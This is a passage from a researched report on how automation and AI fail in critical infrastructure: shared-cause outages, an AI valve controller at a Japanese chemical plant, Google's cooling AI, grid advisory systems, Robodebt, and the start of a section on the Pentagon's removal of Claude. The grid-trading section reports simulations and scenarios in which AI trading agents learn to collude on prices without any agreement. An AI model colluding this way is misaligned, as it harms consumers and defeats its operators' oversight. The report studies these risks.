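≈ 0.0011.

That is roughly eleven times as often, or about once every two and a half years. Each system is as reliable as before, so testing either one alone would reveal nothing wrong.

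Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause, so adding a second backup of the same kind only reduces the chance of total failure from 0.00108 to about 0.00100. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause, from a tenth to a twentieth, reduces it to 0.00059. A company with money for one improvement should therefore probably spend it on making the existing backup different rather than on buying another copy.

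β is hard to estimate. When the main and backup systems run identical programs on identical data, as at NATS, β might be close to 1 for software faults, and the backup would then offer almost no protection against them. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from decades of breakdowns, but nobody has comparable records for AI models, and a new version of an AI model may fail in different ways from the last. The beta-factor model is also crude, since it assumes that a shared cause stops every copy, whereas CrowdStrike's update affected less than 1 per cent of Windows machines.

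### Many sectors, few suppliers

Relying on a big supplier can make sense for each company and still leave society worse protected. Suppose ten supermarket chains run their own ordering systems, and each system is down for five days a year, on unrelated days. All ten then move to one cloud service that is down for one day a year. Each chain has cut its outages by four-fifths. Shoppers could nearly always find a chain with a working ordering system before the move, but now there is one day a year when none of the ten can order stock. No chain has a reason to move back, because its own service has improved.

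Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell well over half of the world's cloud computing, and the leading AI developers rent from them too. *Top 10 AWS News Stories Of 2026 So Far* (Haranas, 2026) lists AWS's partnership with OpenAI and its $100 billion deal with Anthropic, which makes Claude. If a hospital uses Claude and keeps ChatGPT as a backup, both might therefore depend partly on AWS. Both developers also use other suppliers, so an AWS failure wouldn't necessarily stop either. The hospital would struggle to estimate its β, because it can't see which computers its suppliers rent.

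On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at around the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that OpenAI traced its outage to a routing error that began at 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and fixed it in about half an hour, though errors later returned. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that ended at 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

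A common cause is possible but unconfirmed. Anthropic had been renting capacity in one of Elon Musk's data centres since the spring, so the Memphis failure might have affected Claude. OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate fault. People who couldn't use one chatbot might have rushed to its rivals and overloaded them, but none of the three companies gave that as the cause.

The evidence of a knock-on failure is firmer for Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several developers. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reports that Cursor blamed its problems that day on Grok and Claude. Having several suppliers didn't fully protect Cursor when two of them failed together.

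### Cascades people have seen and cascades they expect

In these cases, the failures spread between computer services or hit many users of one product. Researchers also worry that an AI failure could spread from one sector to another, for example from power to water and hospitals. *SoK*, an August 2026 survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, describes several ways this might happen. Many operators could use a model, a library of documents or an update service that an attacker has tampered with. A wrong AI forecast of electricity demand could lead a grid operator to run the wrong power stations. Protective AI systems at neighbouring sites could react to each other and make a disturbance worse.

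Of the survey's 226 sources, 157 dealt with new abilities to attack or defend systems, but only 23 dealt with failures spreading between systems. These counts measure what researchers have written about, not how often things go wrong. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spreading failures sparse, partly because such failures are hard to observe and confirm. They present the ways failures could spread as plausible, and their main example, in which an AI assistant misleads a grid operator, is hypothetical.

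The AWS outage supports one of these mechanisms, since AWS's health checker and safeguard removed working machines. That was rule-based automation, though, and engineers could turn the safeguard off. The outage fits less well with the survey's contrast between physical failures, which it says spread over hours, and AI failures, which might spread at machine speed. AWS's fault was entirely in software, yet the leases took hours to run out. How fast a failure spreads depends on the buffers between systems, which operators can enlarge.

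#### AI and electricity

AI and the electricity grid could come to depend on each other. Data centres need power, and grid companies are starting to use AI to forecast demand, plan maintenance and advise control rooms. If those uses became essential, a blackout could shut down the AI that operators needed to restore power.

One half of this loop is well established, since a data centre stops when its power and its backup generators both fail. Data centres have also disturbed the grid. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and around 60 data centres switched to their own backup supplies almost together. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, which pushed the voltage up, and operators had to act to bring it back down. There was no blackout. The data centres were following ordinary protective rules, which applied whether or not their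 computers were running AI.

The other half, in which losing an AI service causes a blackout or prolongs one, is still a forecast. Whether it could happen depends mainly on timing. Suppose control-room staff could restore a grid in 24 hours with a cloud-based AI system and 72 hours without it, and the data centre has fuel for 48 hours. If staff can reach the AI throughout, they finish a day before the fuel runs out. But if the phone and internet links run out of battery power after eight hours, staff lose the AI while the data centre is still running. They have to do most of the work without it, and the data centre will probably run out of fuel before they finish.

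A grid company can avoid this by keeping the people, software and phones it needs for a restart on its own premises, with its own power supply.

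## Manufacturing and electricity: AI that controls physical plants

The failures at Knight Capital, NATS and AWS all involved rule-based automation. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a machine-learning system has been adjusting two valves since 2022, and the owner reports no problems. The plant makes an ingredient of synthetic rubber and isn't critical infrastructure, but refineries, waterworks and food factories face similar control problems. The plant has a working off switch, so the main question is what would happen after someone used it.

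### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The plant purifies butadiene by distillation, heating a mixture in a tall column so that its ingredients separate. The ingredients boil at similar temperatures, so the liquid in the column has to stay close to a set level. The plant uses waste heat as far as possible and makes up the rest with steam. Rain or a sudden cold spell upsets the balance. Operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the equipment maker Yokogawa.

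Ordinary automatic controllers hadn't managed this job. The replacement, described by Yokogawa (2022), uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error approach that also taught the simulated traders to collude. It reads sensor data through the plant's control system, which tracks pressures, flows and temperatures, and sends settings straight to the valves. Yokogawa and JSR introduced it in four stages:

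1. Engineers built a simulated column from the plant's design and operating data. The program learned there, where its mistakes couldn't spoil anything.
2. They checked its choices against past records, including times when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. If they couldn't explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they trained it further.
3. For six months, operators read the program's suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
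4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022 the program moved the valves itself, for 35 days or 840 hours.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that nobody had to take over during those 35 days and that all the butadiene met the required standard. At one round of adjustments every 15 minutes, the program replaced about 3,360 manual rounds. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023, and by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years.

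Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40 per cent cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions over a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The baseline is the steam operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the plant as a whole saved a smaller share of its energy. The figures come from the controller's seller and its customer, and a comparison with earlier years can also reflect other changes at the plant. Yokogawa's accounts differ slightly on how robust the program was. In 2023 the company claimed that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant, but it later described a new version that started work after the 2022 maintenance shutdown.

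Operators can stop the program at any time and return to the ordinary control system. Written rules limit what it can do, and the plant's alarms and emergency shutdown work independently of it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a staff member recalls that several operators called during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators were evidently watching closely, but their calls suggest that they didn't feel free to stop the AI without asking.

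For this column, however, returning to the ordinary control system means a person adjusts two valves every 15 minutes. That was easy in 2022, when the operators had been doing it for years. It will get harder as they leave, and managers at the plant gave the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for wanting AI. Staff also told Yokogawa that the current model was 100 per cent reliable and that they could go straight back to it if a new one failed, so the backup they had in mind was by then another version of the AI.

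### Why the layer matters

Engineers usually build the controls of an industrial plant in layers, so that a fault in one doesn't disable the others.

| Layer | What it does | At the Yokkaichi column |
|---|---|---|
| Safety shutdown | Stops equipment when conditions become dangerous | Conventional safety systems |
| Basic control | Moves valves to keep readings near their targets | The AI, for two valves |
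| Optimiser | Chooses the targets | Not the AI's job |

The usual basic controller is called PID, after the three terms it adds together:

valve setting = P × gap + I × accumulated gap + D × rate of change of the gap

A PID controller responds to the gap between a reading and its target. It takes into account how large the gap is, how long it has lasted and whether it is growing, and engineers choose three numbers, P, I and D, to set how strongly it responds to each. The controller copes poorly when several disturbances arrive together or the target keeps changing. An optimiser above it sends it new targets, typically using a mathematical model of the plant.

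If an AI optimiser fails, the basic controllers can usually hold the last targets they received. The plant may waste energy for a few hours, but the staff have time to think. If an AI system that moves valves directly fails, no other program is correcting the level, and an operator has to step in. At Yokkaichi, the operator would probably have about as long as the old 15-minute interval to do so.

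Putting AI in the safety layer would be riskier still, because if a single learned model controlled both the column and its safety shutdown, the same error could affect both, as happened with the identical backup at NATS. Sakura said the principle at Yokkaichi was never to make the AI the only safety barrier. But a safety shutdown also stops butadiene production, so someone still has to run the plant afterwards.

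### Google's cooling systems

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the AI that Google used to cool its data centres. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient one that met its safety limits. A separate controller at the data centre checked each action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and conventional rules would then run the cooling. Google reported energy savings of about 30 per cent, up from 12 per cent at the launch nine months earlier.

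DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane later tried a similar system on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings. Every five minutes it considers 100,000 possible combinations. Several neural networks predict what each would do, and the program discards a combination unless

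average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit,

where α sets how cautious it is. Suppose the water must stay at or below 8°C and α is 2. If the networks predict 7.5°C on average with a spread of 0.1, the total is 7.7 and the combination is allowed. If they predict 7.2°C with a spread of 0.6, the total is 8.4 and the program rejects it, although the average looks better, because the networks disagree too much.

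This works only if the predictions are roughly right. All the networks learned from the same records, so their predictions may agree and still be wrong about conditions the records don't cover. The building's ordinary control system therefore checks each action and can change it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the program also hands control back if it can't find a safe action. The survey doesn't count Google's own data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, though Luo and colleagues call its core algorithm similar to theirs. An operator would leave AI mode in the same way whether or not the system uses reinforcement learning.

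To measure the savings, the researchers had the AI and the ordinary controller run the cooling on alternate days, so that both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. These figures are more convincing than Yokkaichi's because they come from a direct comparison. Alternating the controllers also tested the fallback every other day, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

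Google's fallback is a conventional program, so it should last longer than Yokkaichi's, which relies on people who can retire or forget their skills. But the program can still go out of date. If engineers replace a chiller and adjust only the AI, the program's rules may no longer suit the equipment, and nobody will notice until they need the fallback.

### Settings that people cannot hold by hand

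Automatic control often saves money by running a plant closer to its limits. Suppose a tank overflows at a level of 100, and the plant uses less steam the fuller the tank is. Operators working by hand can keep the level within 15 of their target, so they aim for 85. A program that keeps it within 5 can aim for 95. If the program fails and an operator tries to hold the level at 95 by hand, the tank could overflow. The operator has to lower the level to 85, and may not have long to do it.

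The Yokkaichi program keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and the staff hope to reach 2 per cent. One of them told Yokogawa that "a human cannot operate two valves at the same time". Google's program used winter weather to make colder water than normal, which surprised the data centre's operators. Google had limited the program to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings, but planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

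Operators can learn from these systems. Staff at Yokkaichi said that watching the program had given them new know-how, and operators learned from an earlier version of Google's system to spread the cooling across more machines. But an operator who understands why a setting works may still be unable to maintain it themselves.

Returning to manual control gets much harder once a company changes its equipment to suit the AI. For example, a column might need 100 tonnes of steam a day under manual control and 60 with AI, the same 40 per cent saving as at Yokkaichi. After a few good years, the company might replace its boiler with a smaller one that supplies 70 tonnes a day. Operators could still switch the AI off, but if output falls in line with steam, they could then run the column at no more than 70 per cent of its full output, however skilled they are. ENEOS doesn't appear to have done anything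 like this, but a manager looking for savings would have good reason to.

### What AI does in electricity grids

Grid companies had deployed plenty of AI by late 2026, mostly to produce forecasts and advice. *Market Insight*, from the research firm Verdantix, finds that adoption is growing quickly in forecasting and planning but is limited in real-time autonomous control.

The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec uses AI to forecast electricity demand, according to Verdict. A bad forecast can leave a grid short of power, but people and other programs decide how to act on the forecast.

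Engineers want AI to help with "unit commitment", which means scheduling which power stations run and when. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, lists a challenge to speed up this calculation among its current projects, which is evidence of research rather than routine use.

The clearest case of AI giving advice is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid. It also coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, where power companies send it more than 700 requests a day to take equipment out of service, usually for maintenance. Khuhro, who works for OATI, the company that built the system, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that AI agents now check over 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night. OATI calls some of the agents "autonomous", but they analyse,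 monitor and advise, and human reviewers make the decisions. When CAISO announced the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promised in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the AI's suggestions would remain advisory. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a tool from an American national laboratory that helps control-room staff with alarms.

Direct control is rarer and harder to verify. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) say that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous control. Their main example of AI acting on a grid is Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart-meter data to find transformers that are about to fail. The system reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically. However, the review doesn't separate the rerouting from predicting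 faults and sending out crews, so it is unclear how much switching the AI did itself. The system also operated on the local network that supplies homes, where a mistake does less harm than on the high-voltage grid.

An AI system that starts out giving advice can end up in control. Google's operators carried out an AI system's recommendations by hand for about two years before Google automated the job, partly because the operators found it too much work. At CAISO, reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of staff time, or nearly three and a half minutes per request. If managers trusted the AI enough to cut that to five hours, reviewers would still have the final say, but with about 26 seconds per request, they would have little time to do anything except agree.

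Stewart and colleagues warn of operators who can't interpret AI decisions, staff who lose skills, and control systems with no good manual override. They rate autonomous grid control among the uses where a compromised AI system could do the most damage. But they also rate the consequences of not using AI as moderate for grid control and high for fault detection, because people may be too slow to find faults during a large emergency. A grid company that avoids AI to protect its operators' skills could leave its customers without power for longer.

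### Trading agents on a future grid

Even if every control room used AI only for advice, AI outside those rooms could still affect the grid. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a scenario analysis from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a hypothetical grid on which households, power companies and traders use AI agents to buy and sell electricity.

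In one scenario, a favourable weather forecast leads several agents to buy electricity. The price rises, other agents buy because it is rising, and news of the rise attracts still more buyers. Then a power station fails, or some agents sell to take their profits, and the price collapses. In another, rival companies' agents learn to match each other's price rises, and so collude without an agreement, as the traders did in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation. The study also suggests that a mixture of agents with different strategies could swing unpredictably between booms and crashes.

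Some evidence supports parts of this. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation by Paudel and Das in which AI-run charging stations for electric cars learned to collude moderately. They also cite research that found traders copying each other in energy markets during crises. But high electricity prices are different from a blackout, and the scenarios are weaker on how trouble in the market would disrupt the physical grid.

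Home batteries could cause a sudden swing on the grid if many of them responded to the same price signal. Suppose 100,000 batteries, each able to charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts, all switched from charging to discharging at once. Each would change its effect on the grid by 10 kilowatts, for a total of 1,000 megawatts, or two-thirds of the demand that Virginia's data centres dropped in July 2024. Every household could override its own battery, but that wouldn't help a grid operator with only seconds to respond. A rule that spread the switching at random over ten minutes would reduce the change to about 100 megawatts a minute, and it would work whatever the AI agents controlling the batteries had learned.

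### An override that nobody practises

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue for "bounded autonomy", in which an AI system's freedom depends on the task. It might balance a grid by itself, because no person could react within milliseconds. People would supervise its routine work and could interrupt it. They would have to approve important actions, such as restoring power after a failure, and in a crisis they would set the goals and limits themselves. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the idea, but Yokkaichi and Google's data centres both fit it well. In each, the AI had a narrow job, other systems limited what it could do, and operators could turn it off.

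Human control is weakest in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen want people to take charge when events go beyond what an AI system learned in training, but people have practised least for those events, and the paper acknowledges that stress and too much information impair human judgement. The longer the AI works well, the less practice operators get. An operator who joined the Yokkaichi team in 2023 may never have run the column by hand for a whole shift. The companies describe planned responses to an AI malfunction, but not how often anyone rehearses them.

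Bounded autonomy therefore keeps a plant governable in practice only if people also keep the fallback working. At a plant like Yokkaichi, this looks cheap. If operators ran the column by hand for one day every three months, ENEOS would lose about 1 per cent of the year's steam savings (4 days out of 365) and risk producing some substandard butadiene. Operators would get about 32 rounds of practice in each eight-hour shift. Governments could reasonably recommend something similar in their guidance on industrial AI. Experiments on skill loss would be needed to establish how much practice people need.

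A grid is harder to practise on, because a mistake can cut off a city. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend simulators, which are much better than nothing but leave out events that their designers didn't think of. Stewart and colleagues warn of the same gap in simulated data used to train AI. Staff can still practise on real work where a delay does little harm. CAISO could switch off its AI agents one night a month and have its staff review the next day's requests unaided. This planned test would show whether it still had enough people to do 40 hours' work by morning.

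## Public administration: Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Robodebt scheme used tax records to work out who had supposedly claimed too much in benefits, and then demanded the money back. Many of these people owed nothing. The officials behind the scheme had legal warnings before it began in 2015, but they kept it going until November 2019. Staff at Knight Capital, NATS and AWS, by contrast, tried to fix the fault as soon as they noticed it.

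Robodebt was rule-based automation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described it as "a system of business rules" that could take only certain fixed actions (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Most of the details here come from a summary of her report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released.

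### How averaging created false debts

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because the law based each fortnight's benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers reported only each person's total pay over a longer period, often a year, to the tax office. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used a computer program to compare the income people had reported with the employers' totals. If they didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the program divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

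Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting that she has no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

To see how large the false debt could be, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (These rates are illustrative.)

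benefit due on the averaged income = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

false overpayment = 13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

With the 10 per cent penalty that the scheme could add, the department would demand A$6,435 from someone who owed nothing.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't, as the social security researcher Peter Whiteford points out in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Averaging would also have worked in the example if the employer had reported that the woman worked only from July to December, and the program had averaged over those dates. Employers didn't always give the right dates, though, and averaging could still go wrong if someone's hours changed from week to week. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per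 cent differed.

### What changed when staff stopped checking

Officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, the person had usually agreed that the result matched their actual earnings. A compliance officer would review the file, talk to the person and, if necessary, use legal powers to get records from the employer. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the new scheme treated the tax office's figure as the main evidence, even if neither the employer nor the person had confirmed it. The department wanted to process nearly every case online, without staff.

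This moved the burden of proof. Previously, an officer had to find evidence that someone owed money, but under the scheme the person had to go online and show that they didn't, for periods up to five years earlier. Someone who had worked in a café that closed in 2012 might have no payslips and no way to get them. Unlike the department, an individual couldn't compel a former employer to hand over records.

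The department also raised debts against people who didn't respond. When it tried the process on 2,600 people in 2015, about 60 per cent didn't respond. The Commission concluded that, at full scale, the same share of cases would probably lead to inaccurate debts. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from going to her.

The remaining staff had little power to correct mistakes. A whistleblower said in January 2017 that officers weren't allowed to check the computer's results against evidence people had already sent in. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them. Much of the debt collection was also automatic. People still on benefits had 28 days to agree on a repayment plan before the department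 began taking money from their payments, and computers generated most of the orders to seize tax refunds and savings.

Removing staff let the scheme grow enormously. Officers had previously reviewed around 20,000 files for each year of tax records. By late 2016 the department was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. So many people needed help that the department had to hire many temporary workers, and the scheme never made the savings officials had promised.

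In 2017 the department put a person back into the process by requiring a manual step before the computer could average someone's income. Over the next three financial years, between 52 and 66 per cent of debts still relied on averaging, because staff were applying the same unlawful rule. The fault was in the rule, which people had chosen, but automation let the department apply it to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone had looked at their files.

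The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Other counts of the people affected differ, partly because they measure different things. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, while Jones's *Fearful and forceless* reports that 433,000 people had unlawful debts. Two mothers told the Commission that their sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. Holmes was confident that there were other such deaths.

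### Five years of warnings

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on benefits. Lawyers, judges and members of the public repeatedly raised the same problem.

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advised that averaged debts might not comply with the law | Human Services went on developing the scheme |
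| January 2015 | Social Services told Human Services that the law would have to change | Human Services took the word "averaging" out of the proposal |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful in one person's case | Human Services didn't appeal, and didn't change the scheme |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |
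| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors thought a woman suing over her debt had a good chance of winning | Officials took five months to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging broke the law | Officials told the minister five weeks later |

On 19 November 2019, the minister announced the end of debts based only on averaging, about five years after the first legal advice and 32 months after the tribunal ruling. The scheme closed completely on 30 June 2020.

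The tribunal ruling shows why a right of appeal wasn't enough. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, could cancel the debt of the person who had appealed, but it couldn't stop the computer from averaging everyone else's income. Human Services could lose a case one week and send out another 20,000 notices the next. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the scheme continued despite many such rulings. The Commission later recommended publishing first-level rulings that raise important points of law, so that other people can use them.

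A judgment from the Federal Court would have been much harder to ignore. But when a woman named Masterton sued in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt within days. The Commission found that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. The government took a similar approach that June with a second woman, Deanna Amato, until its lawyers advised in October that it had no arguable defence.

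The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also failed to stop the scheme. During the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, officials at Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice, then falsely claimed that Human Services had changed its process in response to it. The Ombudsman relied partly on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and ministers then quoted the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. In 2019 the Ombudsman removed a section on the law from a second report after Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, told him the legal position was "not uncertain".

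### Could officials have stopped it?

The warehouse manager's test is whether money was the only obstacle. By that test, the officials and ministers running Robodebt could have stopped it but were unwilling to. Human Services knew how to suspend averaging, because it did so for many open cases between February and August 2017. According to the minister's diary, he ordered an end to averaging on 8 November 2019, and he announced it 11 days later.

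Stopping the scheme also wouldn't have left anyone without an essential service, because the department could have kept paying benefits throughout. The old method could handle only 20,000 files a year, about 2 per cent of the computer's 20,000 a week. That hardly mattered, because the government would only have been slower to find old overpayments.

The Commission put much of the blame on individuals. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, deliberately misled the Cabinet about the scheme in 2015. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department, knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet, and that in 2017 she stopped her staff from answering a request for legal advice. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had signed a document explaining that the law would need to change. The Commission found that he should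 have asked why the final proposal suggested otherwise.

A later investigation was less severe on some of them. The new anti-corruption agency first declined to investigate the six people the Commission had referred to it, because it didn't expect to find significant new evidence (IDM, *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*, 2024). It later reversed that decision and questioned more than 40 witnesses. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell, for misleading officials at Social Services, and by Serena Wilson of Social Services, for misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared Campbell, Morrison and two others of corruption. The agency didn't refer anyone to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence for a criminal court.

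Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) for questioning witnesses in private. The NACC's findings don't necessarily contradict the Royal Commission's, because corruption has a narrow legal definition, and an official can ignore a warning or fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

Another reading of these events is that the scheme's size and its place in the budget mattered more than anyone's character. By December 2016 the expected savings from this and related measures were an important part of the government's plan to balance its budget. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, believed the Cabinet's decision bound him. The Commission concluded that the focus on savings in 2016 meant "it was never an option to stop".

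Stopping the scheme also became harder over time. Each new debt was another that the government might have to refund, and each public defence of the scheme made the mistake more embarrassing to admit. Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, faced this problem in 2018, when she told Leon that the legal case was strong. If she had said it was weak, she would have had to explain why she hadn't told the previous head of the department a year earlier.

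These pressures help explain why so many people went along with the scheme, but they don't show that anyone was unable to stop it. If the Treasury had agreed to do without the savings, the department could have turned off averaging within days. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme in early 2017, which would have saved the government much of the later expense.

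Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that automation makes a system impossible to govern, but much better evidence that people with working controls may not use them when others bear the harm. The five conditions held for ministers and senior officials, or would have if they had asked. They didn't hold for recipients of the notices, who often couldn't see how the department had calculated the debt or find the evidence to disprove it.

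### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt's averaging was simple enough for an outside lawyer to find the flaw. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to help decide which families to investigate for wrongly claiming childcare benefits. The model gave applications a risk score, based on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. For several years, one factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being shown why the scores were high.

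The model influenced who came under suspicion, and it treated foreign citizens unfairly, but it didn't decide what happened to people once they were under suspicion. If a family couldn't prove it had paid its own share of the childcare costs, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that received €10,000 and couldn't account for €200 might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials thought the law required this, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, which they could do without any model.

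Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. If the authority had chosen families at random, it would have spread suspicion more fairly, but families with small paperwork mistakes would still have faced ruin. If it had kept the model and asked for only the €200, the discrimination would have remained, but far fewer families would have lost their savings.

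Unlike Robodebt at its most automated, the Dutch system had officials checking cases and judges hearing appeals, but neither protected the families. The officials didn't know why the model had picked a family, and the judges upheld the rule that did the most damage. A learned model makes discrimination harder to prove, because families have no written rule to challenge and may never find out that their citizenship counted against them.

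### Automated decisions in 2025 and 2026

Australia still uses software to make decisions about vulnerable people. The Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much help older people get to live at home. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, criticised the tool in its study *Computer Says No*. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, the tool often underestimates what people need, and assessors aren't allowed to correct the result.

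The tool is an algorithm rather than an AI agent, but it raises the same question about appeals. An opinion article on automated decisions about benefits and care (The New Daily, 2026) claimed that even a reviewer at the tribunal can only order the system to assess the person again. If that is right, someone whose answers were recorded correctly will probably get the same result. They would have a formal right to a review, but nobody they could appeal to would have the power to change the outcome. People who appealed against a Robodebt were better off in this respect, because the tribunal could cancel the debt.

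Most of the safeguards are still proposals. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent law on automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations, and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Tin Tức reports that the Attorney-General's Department finished consulting the public in January 2025 but hasn't set a date for a draft. In September 2026, MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a decision was automated, explain the decision and guarantee a review. The lower house was still considering the bill in November.

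Governments elsewhere have begun to use AI closer to the decision. In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, started a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to pay for certain treatments. Only a clinician can refuse payment, and patients can appeal. But the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, so they have a financial reason to refuse, much as Australian officials had a reason to find debts. The clinicians would be a real check only if they had time to read each case and could approve treatment without being penalised.

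AI agents that deal with citizens are at an earlier stage. The British government announced in January 2026 that it would trial an AI assistant for jobseekers with Anthropic. As announced, the assistant would offer guidance and wouldn't decide claims. A citizen could still lose money by following bad advice, and might find that harder to contest than a refusal because there would be no official decision to appeal.

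Even a good appeals process corrects only the cases that people bring. Suppose a program gives 1,000 people the same wrong result and 20 of them appeal and win. The other 980 are no better off unless someone is required to find out why the 20 won and check the rest. After Robodebt, the Commission recommended that the benefits agency watch for tribunal cases that raise wider legal problems and alert senior officials to them. An agency could also recalculate a random sample of decisions by hand every month and suspend the program automatically if too many were wrong. At an error rate close to the one Human Services found in 2014, a sample of ten cases would have been enough to show the problem.

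## The military: the Pentagon's removal of Claude

Australian officials could have stopped Robodebt within days, but for years they chose not to. In 2026, by contrast, American military leaders ordered staff to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but 220 days passed before the Pentagon said they had stopped. Claude is a learned system, so this case involves AI and not just ordinary automation.

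### Where Claude sat in the Maven Smart System

The data company Palantir operates the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. According to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, analysts use Maven to find and sort satellite images, drone footage and other data. They then had Claude and other language models work on the material, for example to identify possible military targets. Officials often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

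Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, much like a chatbot. She said it had no connection to "effectors", meaning anything that acts in the physical world, such as a weapon, so it couldn't fire anything itself. The military says people make the final decisions, as Fox News reported during the war with Iran. A mistake by Claude could therefore contribute to a strike only if people accepted it. They would be more likely to accept it if they were short of time or had got used to trusting Claude, a tendency known as automation bias.

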